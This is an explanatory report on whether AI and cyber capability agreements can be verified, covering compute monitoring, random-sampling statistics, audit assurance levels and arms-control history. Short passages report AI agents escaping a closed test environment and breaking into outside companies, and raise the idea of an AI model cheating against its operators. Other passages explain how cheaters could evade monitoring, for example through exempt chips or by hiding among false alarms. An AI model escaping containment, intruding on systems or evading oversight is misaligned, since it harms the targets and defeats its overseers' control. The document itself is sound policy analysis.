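# Can cyber and AI capabilities be verified effectively, cheaply and without exposing secrets?

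## What would be verified, and why is it an open question?

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment, and judging that evidence. Monitoring is only the gathering. For example, a satellite monitors a missile base by photographing it, but verification also requires analysts and officials to decide whether the photographs show a breach. The inspected party is the state or company being checked, and the inspecting party is the state or body checking it. Technical papers call them the "prover" and the "verifier".

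Most experience with verification comes from physical weapons. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that ran from 2011 to 2026, an American team could travel to a Russian base, pick a missile and count the warheads on it. Cyber weapons and AI models cannot be counted this way. A cyber weapon is software and a trained AI model is a large file, so anyone who has either can copy it, and a disk that holds a copy looks like any other disk.

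*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines AI verification as the ability to attest to claims about how a developer builds and uses AI systems, without compromising the systems' security or the developer's proprietary information. This definition makes protecting secrets part of verification. It is clearer to treat the two separately, because a check can establish whether a claim is true and still reveal far too much. The Board expects verification to deter violations as well as detect them, and to let parties that comply prove it.

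### The parts of an AI system that a check could touch

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which the model processes an enormous amount of data and a program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to bring the outputs closer to what the developers want. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months. Inference is running a model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Training and inference overlap, because much of current training consists of letting the model attempt tasks, which is inference, and then adjusting the weights according to how it did.

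Both kinds of work run on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Data centers hold thousands of them. "Compute" means both this processing work and the chips that do it. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, roughly doubled every six months over a decade, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Many proposals start from the chips because the hardware that produces a model's weights can fill a building, while the weights themselves fit on a few disks.

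A developer can use a cryptographic commitment to show later that it has not altered its records, without revealing them now. It adds random digits to the data and runs the result through a standard formula, which produces a short fingerprint called a hash. Nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash, and even the smallest change to the data produces a different hash. Suppose a developer sends an inspecting party the hash of each day's training log. Six months later, the inspecting party asks for the log of 3 March and its random digits, recomputes the hash and compares it with the original. If the two match, the developer has not changed the log since sending the hash. A match does not show that the log was accurate to begin with, because a developer can also hash a false log.

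### Three requirements and one data center

A verification system has to be effective, meaning that it detects the violations that matter in time for the other side to respond. How likely and how early detection must be is disputed. The system also has to be inexpensive enough that the parties will run it, and no more intrusive than they will tolerate. Intrusiveness is how much verification reveals or disturbs beyond the fact it is meant to establish. Progress on one of these requirements often makes another harder to meet.

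A hypothetical data center has 50,000 AI chips. Hospitals, a bank and several thousand small firms rent 45,000 of them, and the country's armed forces rent the rest. The government has signed an agreement that forbids anyone from training a model to break into foreign computer networks.

Inspectors who could read everything that runs on every chip in a data center would miss very little of what happens there. But they would also see patients' records, banks' models of their own risk and military projects, and a defense ministry is unlikely to agree to that.

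So the parties might settle for instruments that reveal far less. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that engineers could fit to existing hardware. These would measure a chip's energy use and its traffic with other chips, and detect attempts to tamper with the devices. But the Board notes that they cannot show what a computation is about, which is what the parties in this example need to verify. Training a model to attack networks could use much the same power as training one to defend them.

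Another option is to exempt the 5,000 military chips from verification. This would cost nothing and expose none of the army's secrets, but a government that wanted to cheat could do the forbidden run on those chips.

A more ambitious answer is confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data sealed off while a program works on it. Both parties review the program beforehand, each supplies its secret inputs, and each learns only the result. This comes closest to satisfying everyone, but someone has to write the program, both sides have to be convinced that it has no back door, and both have to trust the chip. The Board doubts that the present feature would withstand every attack a state could mount. Even if the technology had no weaknesses, some conflict would remain because basic facts such as a data center's location may be sensitive. The Board calls this the "transparency-security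 tradeoff".

Experts disagree widely about whether better hardware could meet all three requirements at once. For verification mechanisms built into chips and good enough for use between states, the Board reports estimates ranging from tens of millions of dollars and two years to reach production at scale, to "total impossibility". The Board is more confident about a simpler scheme, which it considers technically feasible. A developer notifies an authority before a large training run, and the owner of the data center confirms the notice before releasing the chips. But this scheme depends on the owner's honesty, which is a reasonable assumption inside one country but a poor one when the owner answers to a rival government.

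### Four things an agreement could limit

The difficulty of verification also depends on what the parties have promised. An agreement can limit the tools they possess, the capabilities they have, the activities they carry out (such as training runs) or how they use their tools. The table shows how each limit would apply to a missile, an exploit (code or a technique that uses a software flaw to control or damage a computer) and an AI model.

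| Limit on | Missile | Exploit | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | A state holds no more than an agreed number. | A state keeps no exploits for hospital equipment. | A company holds no copy of a banned model's weights. |
| Capability | No missile flies farther than an agreed range. | No exploit can spread from one network to the next by itself. | No model can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided. |
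| Activity | A state conducts no flight tests. | A state does not look for or buy unreported flaws in listed software. | No training run exceeds an agreed amount of compute. |
| Use | A state does not fire first. | A state does not attack hospitals. | No commander lets a model launch a strike without a human decision. |

Evidence about one part of a missile programme helps verify the others. A state needs factories to build up a stock and flight tests to trust a new design, and outsiders can infer a good deal about a missile's range from its size. Exploits provide almost no evidence of this kind, because a few people with ordinary computers can find one and test it on a private network. Outsiders often can't observe anything until the exploit is used, and then only if the victim notices and can work out who was responsible.

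AI models fall somewhere in between. Their weights are as easy to copy as an exploit, but a very large training run still needs a great many chips and a great deal of electricity, so training leaves a physical trace, while possessing a model leaves almost none. Capability is hard to verify because researchers cannot yet determine it from the weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges the techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for reliable verification to another party. The Board's list of what could be verified covers amounts of compute, the location of systems, data and training practices, adherence to declared protocols and the industry in which a system is used. The list does not include capability itself, but the Board's definition of verification includes test results, which come closest to it.

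The rows also overlap, which is one reason to treat cyber weapons and AI together. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the AI company Anthropic revealed on 7 April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A state with such a model could destroy all its exploits in front of inspectors and lose little, because the model could produce new ones. A limit on possessing exploits is therefore much less useful without some limit on the models.

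### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list saved that day by a GitHub user had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A day later there were more than 1,200 (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools for automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors.

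They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they worry that companies believe they are close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Two disclosures that summer, both listed by Axios, had made this worry more concrete. In June, Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies.

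Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them may be safer if all slow down, but one that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. Verification would let each company promise to slow down on the condition that the others do too. If a company can find out quickly that a rival has resumed, it can resume too, and the rival gains little by cheating. Nolan cites experts who say the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. A long list of signatures is decent evidence that many of the people building these systems want the option to slow down. It is weaker evidence that they would agree on when to use it, and The Decoder found that the signatories disagree among themselves. In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further, urging the companies in a statement on the New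 York State Assembly website (2026) to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

Any such framework that left out China would face the objection that it hands China the lead, and the US and Chinese governments had little to build on. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalist diplomats and security officials ran the talks without institutions that had both the technical capacity to assess frontier models and authority over them.

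The United States and China made a new attempt in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington. They agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which would presumably rule out an international inspectorate.

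Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue there would share methods of testing and create the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would at least be a step toward verifying limits on capability. The two governments announced something different. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying after the meeting that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

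Neither account mentions verification or describes a formal session of the AI dialogue. Five days after the meeting, Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still referred to the next round as set for November, and noted that an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong. Such a channel also carries only what the sender decides to report. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how the military understanding would work. It limits how AI is used, and the best evidence of whether a human approved a strike would be in the command records of the armed forces that carried it out. Neither government is likely to open those records to the other.

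## How much assurance is enough?

Inspectors see only part of what the inspected party does, so any state that signs an agreement accepts some risk that the other side will cheat and get away with it. The assurance level expresses how much of this risk is acceptable, as the minimum probability that inspectors will detect a violation of a given size within a given time. American officials argued for decades about how high this level should be for nuclear treaties, and most of their arguments also apply to AI.

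### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, the US government considered a treaty adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any militarily significant Soviet cheating in time for a response. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, testified that this left the Soviet Union in a "double bind", because cheating on a small enough scale to stay hidden would gain it nothing of military value, and anything larger would be detected in time.

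The physicist Allan Krass defended this standard, mainly on practical grounds, in *The politics of verification*, a chapter of a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He argued that monitors who have to catch every small breach must watch more closely, which produces more false alarms, and that an accusation does lasting damage even after it turns out to be wrong. In the book's conclusion, he wrote that no other standard can keep a verification system working.

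Others thought small breaches mattered a great deal, because a state that tolerates them invites larger ones. Krass calls this the legalistic view, which treats a treaty like a contract. Some people found even the absence of evidence suspicious. The defense analyst Amrom Katz wrote, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass points out that this is true by definition. No amount of evidence can prove that there are no violations, so someone who demands such proof will reject every treaty.

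The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Its first arms control director, Eugene Rostow, wanted provisions that would detect real threats in time and also make ambiguous situations less likely, which in practice meant more on-site inspection. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues for the stricter standard. Its best example is a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. The United States missed it for about 18 months because its intelligence services did not know to look for it. Dewey also complains that Moscow faced almost no consequences for its violations once they were known.

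Dewey was right that the radar was a breach, and the Soviet foreign minister admitted it in 1989. But the radar was still years from completion when the Americans found it, so they had time to respond, which is all Krass's standard requires. Dewey's stronger complaint is that the response was weak, and closer inspection would not have made it stronger.

Krass's standard is fairly easy to meet when both sides have thousands of warheads, because a few more change little. But Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, raises the possibility that a large enough lead in frontier AI would give a state a durable and decisive advantage. If so, a single hidden training run could be a significant violation, and detection after 18 months would be too late for a run that takes weeks or months. A government could therefore accept all of Krass's reasoning and still need a much stricter system than he had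 in mind.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

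Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows how politicians used real technical doubts in arguing over a nuclear test ban. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed that the geology and construction would favor the cheater, and argued that any remaining possibility of evasion ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard such a test would be to carry out and what would happen to a state caught trying. Both arguments had some basis in physics, but physics did not settle which risk was worth taking.

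Sometimes a demand for inspection was a way of avoiding an agreement. Krass cites Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the first strategic arms talks of 1969 to 1972. Nixon had told Smith to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles that carried several independently targeted warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known the Soviets would almost certainly refuse inspection.

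Some numbers are better than others, because instruments have detection limits, evasion takes resources and engineers can measure how often false alarms occur. Suppose that seismographs leave 100 ambiguous tremors a year, one of which is a secret test. Inspectors who visit three of the sites at random have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven visits raise the chance to 7%. If better seismographs reduce the ambiguous tremors to ten, the chance is 30% with three visits and 70% with seven. In this invented case, improving the instruments helps far more than adding four inspections.

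Krass explains that scientists can calculate the probability that a network of seismographs will detect an explosion of a given strength, but not how high that probability should be. The side that fears being cheated might want a 90% chance of detection, while a 30% chance might be enough to deter a state that is thinking about cheating.

### Putting numbers on the standard

An engineer building a verification system would need four numbers from the negotiators: the smallest violation it must catch, the probability of catching it, the time allowed and the number of false alarms the parties will accept. Setting only one of them is not enough. For example, a system that raises an alarm every day will catch every violation, but it will also raise a false alarm on every day without one.

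The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, has worked with such numbers for decades. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a country could make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. How quickly the agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity depends on how long a country would need to turn the material into a bomb. The goal is one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel, from which the country would first have to extract the plutonium, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment.

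These figures are debatable, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. But the agency uses them to decide how often to send inspectors and how precisely the inspectors must measure.

A significant quantity for one agreement can be trivial for another. Krass describes a proposal to verify that the superpowers had stopped producing bomb material, which required a reasonable probability of detecting secret production equal to 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. For plutonium, this meant about a tonne a year, or 125 times the IAEA's significant quantity. The difference makes some sense, because a first bomb transforms a country's position, while one more hardly affects a superpower's. But a violation too small to matter militarily can still be impossible to defend in public. Just 1% of the American stockpile was enough material for at least 1,000 weapons,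 and Brown remarked that a president who called this adequate would quite likely end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

AI has no agreed threshold equivalent to the 8 kilograms of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards. Daley considers a hypothetical US-China agreement to declare all training runs above a certain amount of compute. Negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared run the system must detect, with what probability and how quickly, and how to count a run that a developer splits across several sites. They would also have to revise their answers over time because, while a kilogram of plutonium stays equally dangerous, better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same compute.

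### What random checks can catch

A large data center runs far too many jobs for anyone to check them all, so most proposals rely on samples. Suppose the operator records every job and the inspecting party checks n records chosen at random. If a share p of the jobs violates the agreement, a single check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on an innocent job. The probability that all n checks land on innocent jobs is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of finding at least one violation:

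P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of jobs are violations, the probability that 1,000 checks miss them all is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004, so the inspecting party is almost sure to find at least one. If only 0.1% are violations, that probability rises to 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37, and the chance of detection falls to 63%. The following values come from *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft on how rival states could monitor each other's data centers.

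| Random checks | Detection if 1% of jobs are violations | Detection if 0.1% of jobs are violations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

If each check has a probability p of finding a violation, a 95% chance of detecting one takes about 3/p checks. This number doesn't depend on the total number of jobs, so a data center ten times as large needs no more checks if p is the same. This is the main reason to think verification could be cheap.

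However, the formula uses shares, and a small share of a huge number can still be a large number. The draft's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. If 0.1% of those requests are forbidden, that is about 17 million a day, and an inspecting party that makes 1,000 checks a day will miss all of them on more than a third of days. Its chance of catching one particular request is about one in 17 million. Sampling therefore suits limits on things a cheater has to do on a large scale, such as training a model, but it is a poor defense where one instance can do serious harm, such as a single conversation that helps someone build a weapon.

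Inspectors are more likely to detect a violation the longer it lasts. If the same 0.1% violation continues, 1,000 new checks each day have a 95% chance of detecting it within three days and a 99.9% chance within a week. A cheater who can finish in a day faces only a 63% chance of detection.

All of these figures rest on three assumptions, the first of which is that the records are complete. In the example data center of 50,000 chips, a forbidden run on 500 chips would use 1% of the capacity, and 1,000 checks of randomly chosen hours of chip time would almost certainly find it. If the run used the 5,000 exempt military chips instead, no number of checks would find it. Checks would also miss a run in a data center that the inspecting party does not know about, a problem the draft does not address.

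The inspecting party must also choose records at random, in a way the operator cannot predict. An operator who knew which hours would be checked could cheat in the others. Finally, the check must recognize violations in the records it examines. If it recognizes only half of them, the effective violation rate is p/2, and the 63% chance of detection in the example drops to 39%. If it recognizes one in ten, the chance drops to under 10%.

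### Deterrence and false alarms

Detection is partly meant to deter cheating. The draft takes a condition from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who studied adversaries that cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. Cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught is greater than the expected gain. The penalty therefore has to be a little over 1.1 times the gain when detection is 90% likely, and more than 3.3 times when it is 30% likely. A heavy penalty can make up for a modest chance of detection, but even certain detection does not deter cheating if there is no penalty, which was Dewey's complaint about the 1980s.

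The condition is hardest to meet when the gain is enormous. If a hidden training run could give a state lasting dominance, it is hard to think of a sanction that would outweigh that gain. The other side would have to find the run early enough to stop it or catch up. Daley writes that a system which detects the run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

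A commenter on the draft also suggested that the cheater might be an AI model acting against the wishes of the people who run it. Penalties that fall on a state may not deter such a model.

False alarms weaken deterrence even when the cheater is a state. Suppose the inspecting party makes 10,000 checks a day, and each check has a 0.1% chance of flagging an innocent job. That gives an average of ten false alarms a day. If the operator then starts to cheat on 0.01% of its jobs, the checks will find an average of one real violation a day. The inspecting party will see about eleven alarms a day instead of ten, a difference smaller than the normal daily variation. Because about ten of the eleven alarms are false, the operator can plausibly dismiss them all as malfunctions.

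A cheater cares about the chance of being punished, which is lower than the chance of setting off an alarm. If a violation has a 63% chance of setting off an alarm, and one in ten of those alarms leads to a penalty, the chance of punishment is about 6%. To deter cheating, the penalty then has to be about 16 times the gain. The inspecting party could instead treat every alarm as cheating, but *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that the agreement would then quickly collapse. So the parties need to agree beforehand on a procedure for working out what caused an alarm.

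A second check can remove most false alarms if their causes are random. For example, a stray particle might flip a bit in a chip's memory, but the same error is unlikely to happen twice. If the second check also errs 0.1% of the time, independently of the first, the ten false alarms a day fall to one every 100 days. But if the software misclassifies a certain kind of job, it will probably do so again.

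How serious this is depends on what the parties have agreed to. Checking whether a model is on an approved list only requires comparing files, which leaves little room for error. Deciding whether a conversation was part of a forbidden propaganda campaign takes judgment, and the draft would give that task to other AI models. Several commenters expected these models to produce many false alarms, and one argued that a cheater could hide among the false alarms. The objection seems right for limits on how models are used, at least until someone measures the inspecting models' error rates under attack. It is much weaker for limits on which models may run.

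### Assurance levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of graded assurance to the companies that build the most capable models. It proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | How the audit works | What it could detect | What it would miss | Cost | Feasible |
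|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of testing one system from outside, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety policy | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, with partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs and staff interviews | Negligence; results that the company has cherry-picked | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
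| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to all models and records of compute | Most concealment, including large undisclosed runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

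The two later dates assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They described AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" and thought an agreement between the United States and China might need it, but in January they considered it infeasible.

Unlike the IAEA's goals, the levels don't specify detection probabilities or false-alarm rates. If an auditor at AAL-3 reported that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed threshold, a reader would not know whether the chance of missing one was 1% or 20%. The levels are more useful for showing what kind of cheating an audit would miss. At AAL-1, the auditor largely believes what the company says, which may be acceptable for a customer choosing a supplier but would hardly be enough for a rival government.

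American companies are about to hire auditors without having settled how much assurance the audits should provide. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, with standards for their internal controls to follow in January. The commitment to outside assessment comes from an accord that the White House released in September. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. As things stand, a company could keep its promise either by hiring a firm to test a model from outside for three weeks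 or by opening its logs and staff to auditors for months.

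## Why do even compliant parties resist inspection?

Inspectors who look closely enough to rule out a violation also learn a good deal about what else is there. This can endanger even a party that keeps all its promises, because the inspecting party is often a rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a theory on this transparency-security trade-off. In their theory, a deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two sides go on arming, even though both would be better off stopping.

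### A model of the trade-off

State A worries that state B will arm. The two are dividing something they both want, such as territory or influence, which is worth 1 unit per period. Each period runs as follows:

1. A either offers B a share or takes a costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, which ends the game.
2. B decides whether to let A monitor it, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
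3. If B accepts, it can secretly try to arm.
4. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it fails, A may still detect it.

Under a deal, B doesn't arm and A makes it larger offers in return. A withdraws them if it learns that B has cheated.

Suppose that B admits no inspectors. A then has to rely on national technical means, which are satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence that needs no permission from B. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is possible if

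δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The values in the last column below are only illustrations.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth now | 0.9 |
| λ | The chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period | 0.1 |
| τ | The chance that A detects an attempt that has failed so far | unknown |
| k | What one period of trying to arm costs B | 0.2 |
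| W | What B can expect from a conflict once it has armed | 7 |
| V | What B can expect if the deal collapses before it has armed | 0 |
| S | The surplus, or what the two sides together gain from a deal | 3 |

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, receiving 1 unit every period is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10, today. Without a deal, A expects 7, B expects nothing, and conflict destroys the remaining 3, which is the surplus a deal would save.

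The right side of the condition is B's expected gain from cheating. B has a 10% chance of gaining 7 in the next period, which is worth 0.63 now. Subtracting 0.2 for the attempt leaves 0.43. The left side is B's expected loss. In return for B's restraint, A can give B at most the whole surplus, which is worth 2.7 now. B loses this if its attempt succeeds and becomes public (probability 0.1), or if it fails and A detects it (probability 0.9τ). The deal therefore holds if 2.7 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) is at least 0.43, which requires τ to be at least 6.6%.

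The required chance of detection is low because B has a lot to lose, but it rises quickly if B can arm faster. If λ doubles to 0.2, A needs a 24% chance of detection per period.

When satellites and spies cannot meet the bar, B has to cooperate, for example by admitting inspectors. But what they see may help A in a conflict. Call what A can then expect from a conflict W_A. A monitored deal must also satisfy a security condition:

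1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A could abandon the deal by starting a conflict while B is still exposed, and B could abandon it by expelling the inspectors and arming. If these two options together are worth more than everything they have to divide, no offer can keep both sides in the deal. (The 1 represents the current period, which they have already divided.) In the example, W_A can be at most 9.52.

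Even a leak well below that limit weakens the deal. If the leak makes A expect more from a conflict, A has less reason to pay B for restraint, so the surplus shrinks and B has less to lose by cheating. The next table applies the model's detection condition for monitored deals to the same example.

| What A expects from a conflict, given what monitoring reveals | Surplus | Chance of detection needed |
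|---|---|---|
| 7 (nothing useful revealed) | 3 | 6.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 15% |
| 9 | 1 | 42% |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| More than 9.52 | Less than 0.48 | No deal possible |

So more intrusive monitoring raises the chance of detection, but it can also raise the chance that A needs.

If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. This result applies less well to AI, because it assumes that A can compensate B by conceding on other disputes. A state that expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance might want more than any rival could offer, and Daley thinks such a state would have no incentive to take part in monitoring. The model also leaves out the budget cost of inspections, which Coe and Vaynman consider negligible compared with the cost of an arms race.

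Coe and Vaynman point out in an appendix that, without a deal, state B keeps inspectors out even when state A already knows that B is arming. B no longer has a secret programme to hide, but it still refuses because openness would weaken it in a conflict. A state that isn't arming has the same reason to refuse.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to the danger that inspections posed to Saddam Hussein himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but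 inspecting them would also show how he was guarded. The same office was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes and for his personal security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This is plausible only if disarmament would have satisfied the United States, and the efforts to overthrow Saddam are some reason to doubt that it would have.

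Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear about one. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because conscription let a country expand its army quickly and a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. France insisted that any limits on them include inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing this promise if they learned of the shortage.

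The best evidence that the design of an inspection matters comes from the Cold War. In the early 1980s, American negotiators wanted the right to inspect Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere". They later realised that they could not accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in American weapons plants. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they proposed access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another instrument developed for the treaty, which told missile types apart by the neutrons they emitted, and argues that AI has no comparable test.

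Soviet leaders had also changed their minds, concluding that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that the risk to Soviet power was small. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) cites this shift as evidence that the trade-off depends on what each side believes it has to keep secret, and that these beliefs can change.

The arms races in these three cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman infer that the trade-off explains a substantial part of all failures to control arms. But the 40% figure measures how large the races were, and is only weak evidence of how much of each one the trade-off caused. Some governments also demanded inspections because they expected the other side to refuse, as Nixon seems to have done in the first strategic arms talks.

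In principle, a neutral inspector could protect both sides' secrets by reporting only whether each was complying. But a state might not trust one, because the CIA used the UN inspection teams in Iraq to gather intelligence. Rivals rarely choose neutral inspectors. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other.

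### Which technologies are hardest to inspect?

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains this with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might come across. The table classifies some technologies by these variables. The entry for data centers is based mainly on Daley's description.

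| Technology | Distinguishable? | Integrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes. Missiles sit in silos or on military launchers, while space rockets use well-known launch sites. | Little. They carry warheads or satellites. | Several US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties |
| Nuclear technology | Hardly. The same plant can make fuel for reactors or bombs. | Little. It is expensive and kept apart from other activities. | Intrusive international inspections |
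| Biotechnology since the 1950s | Hardly. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. | Widely, in medicine and industry. | A ban without a standing inspectorate |
| Cyber tools | Hardly. Attackers and security testers can use the same program. | Widely. Almost every organisation runs on networked computers. | No arms control agreement |
| AI data centers | The building is easy to recognise, but the purpose of the work inside is not. | Widely. One site may serve companies, researchers and the military. | No agreement yet |

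Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". The US-Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which began in 1978, ran into both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators kept asking to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove it wasn't one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to settle such questions could expose too much about other American systems.

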